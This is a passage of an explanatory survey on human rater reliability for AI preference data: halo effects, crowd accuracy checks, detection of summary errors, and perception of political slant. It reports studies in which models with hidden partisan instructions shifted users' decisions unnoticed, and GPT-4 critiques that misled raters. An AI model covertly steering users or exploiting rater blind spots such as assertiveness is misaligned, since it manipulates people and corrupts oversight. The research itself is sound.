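Before their conversations, participants said how important each attribute was to them. Chen and colleagues tested whether people who gave an attribute higher priority also rewarded its text measure more when they rated answers. On average over seven attributes, they found no detectable difference. A one-standard-deviation increase in priority changed the measure's weight by 0.09 points (standard error 0.08). For factuality the estimate was −0.30 (standard error 0.28), so people who gave factuality higher priority did not detectably give more credit for informational density, its text measure.

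Chen and colleagues found a smaller gap when they replaced the text measures with other participants' perceptions of the model that wrote the answer. People who gave an attribute higher priority did favour models that others perceived as strong on it (0.93 points, standard error 0.23). Matching each priority with the wrong attribute gave an average close to zero, so the result doesn't just reflect a general preference for good models. Participants therefore seem to have rewarded the attributes they valued, as they and others perceived them. It is unknown how accurate those perceptions were.

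Asking people why they chose an answer doesn't settle why one judgement affects another. When participants said they chose an answer because it was factual, that reason was closely related to how factual they thought it was, but hardly at all to the measured features of the text. Someone who infers factuality from length will sincerely say they chose the more factual answer. Similarly, Nisbett and Wilson's students could report that they disliked the accent, but not what caused the dislike.

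Asking raters more concrete questions may help. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings, and this held when Chen and colleagues used only earlier conversations. Participants' relative priorities among the seven abstract attributes did not predict how much weight they gave length.

### Do correlated ratings prove a halo?

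Two NVIDIA datasets contain separate ratings of correctness and helpfulness. For the first, *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong et al., 2023), about 200 annotators scored answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Helpfulness correlated at 0.8525 with correctness, 0.63 with coherence, and about 0.25 with both complexity and verbosity. Correctness alone explained 72.7% of the variation in helpfulness (0.8525²), and adding the other three attributes raised this only to 73.0%.

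Correctness and helpfulness were even more closely linked in the second dataset, *HelpSteer2*. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) used about 1,000 annotators, with at least three for each answer, and found a correlation of 0.94 between the two. The correlation with helpfulness fell to 0.50 for coherence and 0.06 for verbosity. They suggest that the newer models almost always wrote coherently, so factual accuracy became the main difference between helpful and unhelpful answers. But they had also changed how they collected the data. They excluded about half of all annotations, many because annotators disagreed, and less noise would also raise the correlation.

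A correlation of 0.94 between helpfulness and correctness may mean that annotators marked answers they liked as correct. It may equally mean that wrong answers are unhelpful, as a developer would hope. The definitions also encourage overlap, because *HelpSteer* defined correctness as including all pertinent facts without errors. An answer that omits an important fact is therefore less "correct" as well as less helpful, even if every claim in it is true.

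Different annotators agreed on correctness with a weighted kappa of 0.79, and equally on helpfulness. If an annotator's errors on the two attributes were independent, noise would limit the correlation between them to about 0.79 for single ratings, even if correctness and helpfulness were the same thing. For averages of three annotators, a standard formula raises the limit to about 0.92. The observed correlation of 0.94 is slightly higher, which suggests that each annotator's errors on one attribute carried over to the other, but the margin is small and kappa only approximates reliability. Shared errors also need not come from a halo effect, since an annotator who wrongly believes that a claim is false will mark the answer down on both attributes.

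Experiments would give a clearer answer. Suppose a developer writes four answers about Somnel, combining a gain of either nine or forty minutes with either a sensible or a jumbled order of information. If helpfulness ratings fall when only the figure changes, raters notice the error and consider wrong answers unhelpful. If correctness ratings fall when only the order changes, something other than correctness is affecting them. Both can happen at once, and the developer can measure each effect separately. The developer could also give half the raters the trial report, to see how much less the order affects correctness ratings when raters can easily check the figure.

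Without running an experiment, a developer can ask one group of raters about correctness and another about helpfulness. If the two ratings correlate much less than when the same people give both, part of the original correlation came from individual raters' own impressions. But a liking for neat layout that all raters share would still raise both ratings, so the developer also needs an answer key. Among answers that are equally accurate according to the key, those rated more helpful shouldn't tend to be rated more correct.

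When analysts try to statistically separate a halo from the real relationship between traits in existing ratings, the estimate depends on what they treat as true quality. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, a single-author preprint, Sunkavalli (2026) examined school essays that trained raters had scored on several traits. The raters' raw trait scores correlated at 0.54 to 0.74, which is not by itself evidence of a halo, because students who organise an essay well often write good sentences too. Sunkavalli fitted a model that predicts scores from the quality of the essay and the severity of the rater, then correlated what the model left unexplained. These leftover correlations ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 when the model used only human scores, and from 0.36 to 0.59 for the same human raters when it also included scores by language models.

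In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024), human scores for coherence and consistency correlated at 0.315, while GPT-4's correlated at 0.979. Unless the human scores were extremely noisy, a real relationship between the two attributes can't explain both figures. GPT-4 produced several scores in one reply, so earlier scores could influence later ones. People who answer several questions on one form may be influenced in the same way, though less strongly. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, reports evidence that rating each criterion in a separate task makes the ratings less correlated but costs more. Lower correlation doesn't prove that the ratings are better, though, because random answers would also lower it.

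### Can crowd raters tell properties apart?

A strong enough halo would reduce every rating to one judgement of good or bad. Factor analysis can test for this by modelling many ratings as weighted sums of a few unseen factors. The model resembles the equation above, but it doesn't show which factor is a true property and which is an impression.

Pham, Manakhimova and colleagues (2026) report such an analysis from an earlier stage of their project in *Assessing Quality of Experience in Natural Language Generation of German Text*. German-speaking crowd raters judged 45 machine translations and 40 automatic summaries on about 20 pairs of opposite adjectives, such as "simple–complicated" and "precise–vague". After the researchers removed careless responses, each text had roughly 10 to 20 usable ratings. The analysis found four factors for each task. Pham and colleagues interpret these as precision,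 complexity, grammaticality and transparency for translations, and as linguistic logic, complexity, clarity and predictability for summaries.

The ratings therefore reflected more than a single impression. For instance, raters could call a summary simple without also calling it precise. However, the four factors were not cleanly separated. The first factor explained 53% of the variation for translations and 54% for summaries. A large shared impression could produce this result, but so could real differences in quality. The last factor for summaries explained only 2.6%, and two of the four factors in each task consisted of a single adjective pair. The researchers had also dropped pairs that were related about equally to several factors, and pairs that the factors explained poorly. This is normal when developing a questionnaire, but it removes some of the items that would show one property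 affecting the rating of another.

In a second round, other raters judged texts on only one adjective pair per factor, and their ratings correlated with those from the first round at about 0.8. So the dimensions are repeatable, at least for German texts from older systems. These results don't show whether the raters could separate accuracy from the other properties, because they were told to judge the language and disregard the content as far as possible. The items closest to accuracy were "precise–vague" and "complete–incomplete", and these fell under the same factor in both tasks. In the summaries, that factor also included "coherent–incoherent" and "logical–illogical".

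## How well do crowd raters judge accuracy when asked about it directly?

Hosking's crowd raters missed most factual errors even when told to look for them. In research on online misinformation, however, groups of similar workers have come close to the verdicts of professional fact-checkers. The difference in tasks could explain the gap. A chatbot's answer may make twenty claims, often with reasons to believe them, while a headline usually makes one and rarely gives reasons. Raters' time, knowledge of the subject and access to web search could also matter.

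### Small crowds and news headlines

For *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (2021), Allen, Arechar and colleagues recruited 1,128 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Facebook supplied 207 articles, which its algorithms had picked because they were widely shared, likely to be misleading, or about civic or health topics. Each participant judged 20 of them from only the headline and opening sentence, plus the publisher's web address for half of the participants. Participants spent a median of 23.5 seconds on each article. Three professional fact-checkers read the full articles and researched the claims.

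The three fact-checkers often disagreed. Their accuracy ratings correlated with each other at 0.62 on average, and all three gave the same verdict (true, misleading, false or unsure) on only 49% of articles. Allen and colleagues drew random crowds with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and compared each crowd's average rating with the fact-checkers' average. When participants saw the publisher, a crowd of eight reached a correlation of 0.58, which was not significantly below the 0.62 between fact-checkers. A crowd of 22 reached 0.66, which was significantly above 0.62.

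This comparison flatters the crowd. The 0.62 relates one fact-checker to another, but the 0.66 relates the crowd to an average of three fact-checkers, which contains less individual error. If single ratings correlate at r, a standard formula gives the reliability of an average of k of them:

reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The average rating of three fact-checkers has a reliability of 0.83. The crowd's correlation with a single fact-checker should then be about 0.66 × √(0.62/0.83), or 0.57. By this estimate, the crowd's ratings correlated with a fact-checker's slightly less than another fact-checker's did (0.62), which is still impressive given that the crowd did no research.

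Allen and colleagues also tested whether the ratings could sort articles into true and not true. A crowd of 26 raters who saw the publisher rated a random true article above a random article that wasn't true 86% of the time. With a fixed cutoff for counting an article as true, the crowd matched the fact-checkers' most common verdict on about 83% of the articles where the fact-checkers were unanimous and 74% of those where they weren't.

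Individual participants often misjudged headlines, but averaging their ratings worked because many of their errors cancelled out. A developer who collects only one rating per answer has no other ratings to offset that rater's errors.

The result held when Allen and colleagues replaced the fact-checkers with four professional journalists, and the crowd did even better on headlines that researchers had chosen for an earlier study. *Crowds Can Effectively Identify Misinformation at Scale* (Martel, Allen and colleagues, 2023) reviews further favourable research, but it shares three of its four authors with the 2021 study, so it isn't an independent replication.

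Crowds may also find headlines unusually easy to judge. Allen and colleagues describe most of their headlines as implausible, so raters could use plausibility as a cue for accuracy. That cue works poorly on a chatbot's answer, where a typical error is a plausible but wrong figure, such as forty minutes for Somnel instead of nine.

### Seven dimensions of truthfulness

Soprano, Roitero and colleagues (2021), in *The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness*, asked MTurk workers to judge more than whether political statements were true, because a correct statement can still tell only part of the story. They took 120 statements from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation that uses six levels of truth, and 60 from the Australian broadcaster ABC, for which they used three levels. Each level had equal numbers of statements from that country's two main parties.

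Ten workers judged each statement. A worker first rated its overall truthfulness and had to give a web page as evidence, using a search engine that hid the fact-checkers' own sites. The worker then rated, from −2 to +2, how far the statement had each of these qualities:

- correctness
- neutrality, as opposed to bias
- comprehensibility
- precision
- completeness, as opposed to telling only part of the story
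- trustworthiness of the speaker
- informativeness

Workers earned $2 for nine statements and two more that served as quality checks. Of the 681 who began, 355 quit and 126 failed the checks, leaving 200.

The workers' average ratings of overall truthfulness rose with the level experts had assigned. Soprano and colleagues call this agreement good, but the trend is in averages across groups of statements. When they used the workers' overall truthfulness ratings to predict the expert label, the effect size ω² was only 0.02, which means the ratings explained roughly 2% of the variation. Workers also leaned towards agreeing with statements, including false ones.

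A machine-learning program did better, assigning the right PolitiFact level 56% of the time, compared with 17% by chance. Its most useful inputs were the text of the workers' searches and of the results they chose. Each statement had ten judgements, which may have been split between the training and test data. If so, the program could have recognised statements from its training data, so this result is weak evidence that the ratings themselves are accurate.

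Workers hardly agreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected statistic like kappa, ranged from 0.02 to 0.08 across the dimensions. If alpha is approximately the correlation between single ratings, the formula above gives the average of ten workers' ratings a reliability of 0.17 to 0.47, so more than half of the variation in even the averaged ratings would be noise.

### Are the seven dimensions independent?

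Soprano and colleagues conclude that the dimensions are independent and that none is redundant, partly because the dimensions were related to overall truthfulness to different degrees. For the averaged PolitiFact ratings, Kendall's τ, a correlation between rankings, was 0.30 for comprehensibility, 0.48 for neutrality and 0.60 for the speaker's trustworthiness. Correctness was the best predictor of overall truthfulness, with an ω² of 0.228 against 0.019 for the next best. In addition, only 12% of workers used the same label for overall truthfulness and all seven dimensions, while 39% used three different labels. Soprano's doctoral thesis, *In Crowd Veritas* (2023, revised 2025), repeats the 12% figure and the argument for independence, but it uses the same data and so doesn't test the claim again.

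The 12% figure shows that most workers didn't click down a single column, but not that they could tell the properties apart, because random clicking would produce even more variety. A worker who chose at random from five labels eight times would use about four different labels on average, and would choose the same label every time in about one of 78,000 attempts.

The ratings also seem to have been closely linked. For the PolitiFact statements, averaged ratings of correctness and overall truthfulness had a Pearson correlation of 0.86. If a worker's errors on the two questions were unrelated, noise would limit that correlation to about 0.47. The correlation in *HelpSteer2* also exceeded its limit, but by much less. Workers probably carried much of their first answer over to the second, which is reasonable when the two questions mean nearly the same thing.

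Workers also answered the later questions very quickly. They spent an average of 85 seconds on overall truthfulness, including the search. The reported times for the other questions rise in nearly even steps, in the order listed, from 3.0 seconds for correctness to 9.4 for informativeness. This suggests that the times are cumulative and that each dimension took about one second. Soprano and colleagues suggest that workers had already thought about the dimensions while checking the statement. That's possible, but a worker who looked for evidence that a claim is true may not have looked for what the speaker left out.

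Soprano and colleagues acknowledge that they can't check whether a low rating for neutrality or completeness was right, because the experts had labelled only overall truthfulness. They also found that combining the dimensions predicted the expert verdicts no better than overall truthfulness alone.

Allen and colleagues' participants separated the properties even less. They too answered seven questions, including whether the article was true, whether it was objective and whether its writing was unbiased. The answers were so consistent across questions (Cronbach's alpha 0.96, which implies an average correlation of about 0.77 between questions) that the researchers averaged them into one score. False headlines may really have been more biased, or participants may have given headlines they disbelieved low ratings on every question. Either way, a model trained on these ratings could hardly learn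 to distinguish a false claim from a slanted one.

### Faithfulness in machine-written summaries

When raters judge whether a summary is faithful to its source, they have to check several claims at once, but they can consult the source. They therefore need no outside knowledge and can in principle find every error by reading.

Crowd raters have judged accuracy poorly. *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) had five MTurk workers and three experts score summaries of 100 news articles for coherence, faithfulness, fluency and relevance. The correlation between the two groups' average scores was close to zero. One summary was faithful but repeated the word "camera" three times in a row. Experts gave it 5.0 out of 5 for faithfulness and 1.7 for fluency, while the workers gave it 3.2 and 2.8. The workers seem to have treated clumsy writing partly as a factual problem.

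Agreement within each group would not have revealed the mismatch between workers and experts. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49 among the workers and 0.41 among the experts, rising to 0.71 after the experts reviewed their largest disagreements. The near-zero correlation may exaggerate the workers' weakness on faithfulness, because the experts gave most of the 16 systems an average above 4.6, leaving little variation to detect. This limitation applies less to coherence, for which the experts' average scores ranged from 2.28 to 4.18. The systems also date from 2017 to 2019 and made cruder mistakes than current models.

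Raters' accuracy is easier to score when the errors are planted. In a screening test for *LongEval* (2023), MTurk workers with good approval records correctly judged whether summaries contained planted errors 62% of the time. Freelancers with professional writing experience, hired through Upwork, scored 90%. Agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters), was 0.15 among the workers and 0.71 among the freelancers. Both groups did the same task, so its difficulty alone can't explain the workers' low score. Differences in skill, care and pay could all have contributed.

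In *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) found a similar gap with fluent summaries by GPT and Claude models. They collected 32 short stories from Reddit, most under a page long, and three summaries of each. Four MTurk workers and four Upwork freelancers judged each summary, which passed with a group if at least three of its four raters called it faithful to the story. The MTurk workers passed 97% of the summaries, and the Upwork freelancers passed 64%. The researchers report passing 45% themselves, although other figures in their paper imply 55%.

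The researchers then had three Upwork freelancers judge every sentence. The paper's detection rates imply that the researchers found errors in 19 of the 61 summaries the freelancers had passed, even though kappa was 0.85, which many developers would accept as proof of good labels. In one case, a summary said the narrator dreamed of finding love on Valentine's Day, when in the story he lures a woman to his home to kill her and eat her heart. The researchers also missed 11 of the 35 unfaithful summaries the freelancers had caught, and before discussion all three researchers agreed on only 46% of the labels.

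Errors by newer models were also harder to spot. All three freelancers caught the error in 9 of the 15 unfaithful summaries by the study's older models, but in only 5 of the 20 by its newer models, which date from 2024 or earlier.

How much raters agree also depends on the kind of error. In *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (2022), MTurk workers who had passed a qualification test had an agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) of 0.56 on whether a summary added facts that its source didn't contain, but only 0.19 on whether it distorted facts that the source did contain. A rater can notice an unfamiliar name by skimming, but has to compare the two texts closely to see that a summary has swapped who did what.

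The form of the question also has some effect. *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2021) found that crowd judgements were largely reliable when workers picked the best and worst from a set of summaries, but that the reliability of ratings depended on the scale and the dataset.

### Subject knowledge

Biomedical expertise did not improve agreement on verdicts about medical claims in *What Makes Medical Claims (Un)Verifiable?* (2024). Kappa was only 0.24 among crowd raters without medical training and 0.22 among people with biomedical expertise. However, the experts' combined verdicts matched those of the researchers' own trained annotators more closely than the lay crowd's did, so expertise may have improved validity.

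Allen and colleagues found that participants with more political knowledge agreed more with the fact-checkers. Using only these participants did not significantly improve the agreement of a crowd of 26 with the fact-checkers, but it roughly halved the number of people needed to match the fact-checkers' agreement with each other. Political knowledge therefore matters most when few people judge each item, as is usual in preference data.

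### When the answer argues for itself

Chatbots often supply reasons with their answers. Like length, an explanation is a useful cue only if it goes with accuracy. Suppose 80% of a model's answers are right, and it gives a detailed, confident explanation with 90% of its right answers but only 45% of its wrong ones. The chance that an explained answer is right is then

(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.45) = 0.89

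If the model explains its wrong answers as often and as well as its right ones, the chance falls back to 80%. A rater who can't check the content can't tell which kind of model wrote the answer. Likewise, "I'm certain" is informative only if it appears in a smaller share of the model's wrong answers than of its right ones. The length and tone effects in the PRISM ratings and Hosking's experiments are consistent with raters giving such signals too much weight, though neither study isolated the effect of an explanation.

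Subbiah and colleagues tested a related kind of argument by having GPT-4 list possible errors in each summary, with reasons. Three new freelancers saw the list before they judged the summary. They caught 16 of the 21 errors that one of the original three freelancers had missed, while the researchers, working without the list, caught 11. But the new freelancers also rejected 36 of the 61 summaries that the original freelancers had passed. Some of these summaries contained real errors that the original group had overlooked, but in at least one case all of GPT-4's objections were wrong and one of them still convinced the new freelancers.

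### What a flag is worth

The value of an accuracy label also depends on how common errors are. Suppose 20% of 1,000 answers contain an error, and raters catch 60% of these errors but wrongly flag 10% of the sound answers:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with an error | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Sound answers | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Flags are correct 60% of the time (120 of 200) and passes 90% of the time (720 of 800). Overall, 84% of the labels are correct, but a rater who passed everything would be correct 80% of the time.

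If the model improves until only 5% of its answers contain errors, and the raters stay equally good, they will flag 30 bad answers and 95 sound ones. Only 24% of their flags will be correct. The same raters' flags therefore become less reliable as models improve, even before the models' errors become harder to spot.

A developer could train a reward model on these labels by pairing each flagged answer with a passed one and treating the passed answer as better. With the original 20% error rate and random pairing, the passed answer is more accurate in 54% of pairs (0.6 × 0.9) and less accurate in 4% (0.4 × 0.1). In the other 42%, both answers are sound or both contain an error. If raters' mistakes were random, the pairs in which the passed answer isn't more accurate would mostly add noise. With enough data, the reward model could still learn to score accurate answers higher, provided it could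 detect the errors itself.

Raters' mistakes are probably not random, given how many errors Hosking's raters missed in assertive text. Suppose half of the answers are assertive and half hesitant, with the same error rate, and that raters are more suspicious of the hesitant ones:

| | Assertive answers | Hesitant answers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 500 | 500 |
| Errors flagged | 30 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
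| Sound answers flagged | 20 of 400 | 60 of 400 |
| Share of all answers flagged | 10% | 30% |

Across both groups, raters catch 60% of errors and wrongly flag 10% of correct answers, as before. But they flag hesitant answers three times as often as assertive ones, although both are equally accurate. A reward model that couldn't check the facts would learn to score assertive answers higher, and more labels of the same kind would only make it learn this more precisely.

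## Can crowd raters recognise slanted framing?

Slanted framing is harder to rate than accuracy because the slant may lie entirely in what the writer left out. Fair-minded people who have read the full record of an event may also disagree about which facts a short summary needs, and each will judge a summary partly by how closely it matches their own view.

### Rewording a fact and choosing among facts

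Political communication researchers distinguish between two kinds of frame (Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues, 2026, *When AI Rewrites the News*). An equivalency frame presents the same fact in more positive or negative terms, while an emphasis frame changes which considerations seem to matter.

Suppose a city's bus drivers vote on a strike, with 60% in favour and 40% against. "Six in ten drivers voted for the strike" and "Four in ten drivers voted against the strike" are an equivalency pair, because a rater can get from one to the other by subtraction, without knowing anything else about the strike.

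Selection is harder to spot. Here are two summaries of the same event:

- Drivers whose pay had not risen for four years stopped work for six days and won a 3% rise.
- Drivers stopped work for six days, and 1,100 patients missed hospital appointments.

Both summaries are accurate, but someone who reads only the first will probably sympathise with the drivers, while someone who reads only the second will probably think of the patients. Nothing in the first summary would lead a rater to wonder about hospital appointments. A rater who sees the two side by side can find both omissions without doing any research.

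Early work with crowd workers dealt with wording. In 2013, Marta Recasens and colleagues gave MTurk workers Wikipedia sentences in which an editor had later changed a single word to remove bias, and asked them to find that word. The workers picked it in a little over a third of the sentences, which is far better than guessing. But they knew that each sentence contained a biased word, whereas someone rating a chatbot's answers doesn't know whether there is one. Some "wrong" choices may have been reasonable, since a sentence can contain several loaded words. If the slant comes from the choice of facts, there may be no biased word to find.

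Adding a fact can also reverse a rater's impression. Lior, Naccache and Stanovsky (2025), in *Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs on Naturally Occurring Texts*, took 1,000 clearly positive or negative statements from Amazon reviews and had GPT-4 add a clause with the opposite tone. Five MTurk workers then judged whether each result was positive or negative overall. One reviewer had complained that the sweetener aspartame caused memory loss and stomach trouble. GPT-4 added that this had encouraged the reviewer to seek healthier alternatives, and four of the five workers called the statement positive. They weren't necessarily wrong, because the clause adds information, but the complaint was unchanged. A writer can therefore strongly influence how raters feel about a fact by choosing what to put beside it.

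### Slant between two familiar parties

Crowd raters recognise slant best when it favours one of two political parties they already know. The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 language models from eight companies. More than 10,000 Americans compared the anonymised answers in pairs and judged their partisan slant. They made 180,126 judgements, or about 18 each, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

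Participants saw nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions as left-leaning, according to *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025), an article from Stanford's business school. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did, and saw it in models from all eight companies, while Democrats saw it in models from seven.

Agreement between political opponents is better evidence of validity than agreement between people who think alike, because a Democrat has no obvious partisan motive to say that an answer favours Democrats. Hiding the models' names also prevented raters from judging an answer by which model wrote it. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say that ChatGPT is biased against their party, so raters who saw its name could have decided an answer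 was slanted before reading it.

However, as with the crowds that judged headlines, we can infer little about any single rater from a good average. Suppose each rater identifies the direction of a slant only 54% of the time. Over 100 judgements, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so 54% is hard to distinguish from guessing. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had at least 7,500 judgements per model on average. If those judgements were independent, the standard error would be about 0.6 points, and 54% would be clearly better than guessing. A survey can therefore show that a model leans left even if individual participants hardly notice.

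Some of the slant was also easy to see. When asked whether the United States should keep the death penalty, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba argued for abolition, and participants judged the answer left-leaning. Harrison points out that the answer mentioned neither victims' families nor deterrence, but raters didn't need to notice those omissions to see the slant, because the answer openly took a side. The study is good evidence that Americans recognise a partisan position, but weaker evidence that they recognise a partisan selection of facts.

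### Does a neutral tone pass for balance?

When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, participants saw less slant and rated the answers as higher in quality. The neutral answers more often contained words such as "balance", "complex" and "sides". In Harrison's example, a Google model also gave strong arguments for and against the death penalty, so the improvement went beyond wording. Still, raters may have used the careful wording as a cue for balance, much as they seem to use confidence as a cue for accuracy. To separate the effect of wording from that of actual balance, researchers would have to put the same careful phrases into an answer that left out one side's best arguments.

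Khatiwada and colleagues had language models rewrite political news with a neutral or an extreme tone and with balanced or one-sided framing, and assigned 45 MTurk participants to each of the four combinations. Readers found balanced articles more biased when the tone was extreme, which suggests that emotional language affects ratings of bias even when both sides are present. The groups were small, though, and the paper's emphasis varies. The abstract stresses the harm done by extreme tone, while the introduction describes the changes due to tone as minimal and gives framing the larger role in perceived bias.

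In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes a later run with models released by late summer 2025. Republicans again saw more left-wing slant than Democrats, but Democrats still saw it in three of the five major models. Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave much higher quality ratings to answers they considered unslanted. Hall concludes that people generally want neutral answers to contested political questions. A halo effect could produce the same pattern if participants called the answers they liked "unslanted". Each party's supporters also rated answers slanted towards their own side higher than their opponents did.

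Neutrality is also the wrong target for some questions. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall chose topics on which people weigh values differently, and Hall warns that answers users find neutral may be factually wrong. If the evidence supports only one side of a dispute, an answer that gives both sides equal space is slanted.

### The rater's own position

Partisans tend to see even-handed coverage as biased against their side, which psychologists call the hostile media effect. A simple equation can represent it:

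perceived slant = t − k × p

The slant a rater perceives can be modelled as t − kp, where t is the text's position, p is the rater's position and k is how strongly the rater's position affects the judgement. Negative numbers mean left and positive numbers mean right. If Democrats are at −1, Republicans are at +1 and k is 0.5, a text at −1 looks like −0.5 to a Democrat and −1.5 to a Republican. Both see a left slant, but the Republican sees a stronger one, as in the survey. A text at 0 looks slightly right-wing to the Democrat and slightly left-wing to the Republican.

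If half the raters come from each party, these errors cancel out. If 80% are Democrats, the average rater is at −0.6, and every text looks 0.3 further right than it is. A developer who trained a model until these raters saw no slant would end up with a model at −0.3.

Recruiting a politically balanced panel takes effort. For *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) surveyed Americans through the recruitment site Prolific, where participants in their pilot studies had leaned liberal. They set quotas and filled those for liberals and moderates within days, but had to reopen the survey for conservatives and raise the pay from $2.25 to $3.00. A developer who recruited raters without asking about their politics would probably get a panel that leans liberal.

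### Neutrality as balanced approval

Stray and colleagues avoid asking raters where the middle is. They ask people on each side of an issue whether they approve of an answer. For a prompt x and an answer y, let s₁(x, y) and s₂(x, y) be the average approval from the two sides. The Pareto frontier P(x) contains every answer that no other answer beats, where beating means scoring higher with one side and at least as high with the other. The neutral answer is then

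y* = the answer y in P(x) with the smallest |s₁(x, y) − s₂(x, y)|

They call this the point of maximum equal approval. Requiring answers to be on the frontier excludes those that both sides dislike equally, such as many refusals.

To test the definition, the researchers took 200 prompts on 20 issues from Reddit, many of them politically charged. Five models answered in their usual way. GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer for each side, stating that side's arguments as facts, and a balanced answer with a short paragraph for each. The 7,434 participants gave their own position on four issues and read one answer on each. Approval ran from 0 to 1, and these are some of the averages:

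| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude, usual answer | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Grok's usual answers had as small an average gap as the balanced ones, but both sides liked them less. Grok's answers were on the frontier for only 5% of issues, compared with 85% for the balanced answers. Of the eight types of answer, the balanced one came closest to maximum equal approval on 60% of issues.

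### Does approval measure slant or agreement?

A rater's approval of an answer largely measures whether they agree with it. The same kind of one-sided answer scored about 0.27 higher with raters whose side it supported than with raters whose side it opposed. A large gap between the two sides' ratings shows which side an answer favours, although no individual rating does.

Average approval again depends on the mix of raters. On average, people rated an answer favouring their own side 0.06 higher than the balanced answer, and one favouring the other side 0.21 lower. The balanced answer therefore gets the higher average approval unless one side makes up more than about 78% of the raters (0.21/0.27). Above that share, a developer who selected answers by approval would choose one-sided ones. The threshold also differs by issue. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced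 answer than for an answer on their own side, compared with an average drop of less than 10% across issues. Stray and colleagues attribute such drops to people disapproving of the other side being included at all, since every balanced answer gave both sides a paragraph.

Participants also rated the statement "This AI response is fair". Agreement was at most 2% lower for balanced answers than for one-sided answers on the participant's own side. If "fair" meant "free of slant" to these raters, the one-sided answers should have scored far lower, because they gave no arguments for the other side. Raters either didn't notice a slant in their own favour or didn't think it unfair. Responses to the survey's seven statements, which also covered bias, trust and whether the answer included the participant's view, all correlated strongly, which again looks like a single general judgement.

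Democrats in the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall did recognise slant in their own party's favour. One possible reason is that they were asked a different question from the participants in Stray's study. A person can say that an answer favours Democrats and still think it fair. Those Democrats could also compare the answer with another, while Stray's participants read each answer alone.

Balanced approval still has an advantage in detecting omissions, because people who oppose a view often know the arguments its supporters leave out. A hospital patient would object to the first summary of the bus strike, and a driver to the second. But if neither of them knew that the city had already budgeted for a 3% rise, they could approve equally of a misleading summary that left it out. Stray and colleagues accept that approval isn't the same as truth. They expect people to object to misleading arguments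 from the other side, which would push models towards factual answers, but leave testing this to future work.

### Slant that changed readers' opinions

Another way to find slant is to measure its effect on readers. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Democrats and Republicans talk with a version of GPT-3.5 that had hidden instructions to be liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, participants acted as a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services, and could revise their budget after talking with the model. Democrats who talked with the conservative model cut education by 5.7 percentage points on average and gave veterans 5.5 points more. Republicans who talked with the liberal model cut public safety by 6.6 points and gave education 5.0 points more.

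Fisher and colleagues also used GPT-4 to label how the models argued in the conversations. They found no significant difference in persuasion techniques, but the framing differed, so the slant came partly from what each model emphasised. The conservative model talked more about security and safety than the neutral model did, while the liberal model differed most from the neutral model on fairness and economic themes.

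Fisher and colleagues measured whether participants noticed the bias. After both tasks, 54% of those who had talked with a biased model said it was definitely or likely biased. With about 187 people in those groups, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 47% to 61%, which includes the 50% expected from random guessing. Even a higher figure would mean little without the share of people who thought the neutral model was biased. Those who noticed the bias shifted about as much as those who didn't, although the researchers caution that the study may have been too small to detect a difference.

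Warning people about a bias may work better than leaving them to notice it. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, ChatGPT was less persuasive about economic misconceptions when participants were told it was biased against their party. But warned raters may also discount a source's accurate claims, so a warning doesn't necessarily improve their judgement of the text.

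The slant can also be unintended. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) gave 1,912 Americans summaries of a 1919 general strike in Seattle and of 1968 student protests for better representation of ethnic minorities in university teaching. Some summaries came from Wikipedia. GPT-4o wrote the others, which were all factually accurate, with no political instructions, a liberal framing or a conservative framing. Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

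| Summary | Average opinion afterwards |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o, no political instructions | 3.57 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 |

All three GPT-4o versions differed significantly from Wikipedia. The version without political instructions had a small effect of 0.14 standard deviations. If opinions are roughly normally distributed, its average reader ended up more liberal than about 56% of Wikipedia's readers, compared with 50% if the two texts had the same effect. Wikipedia isn't perfectly neutral, so the difference could partly reflect a slant in Wikipedia's summaries.

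The published article reports how readers' opinions moved but not whether they noticed any slant, so it can't show that the framing worked unnoticed. Researchers can detect an effect this small only by comparing hundreds of readers of each version, and a rater who reads one summary can't know what they would have thought after reading another.

### A familiar axis and a second version

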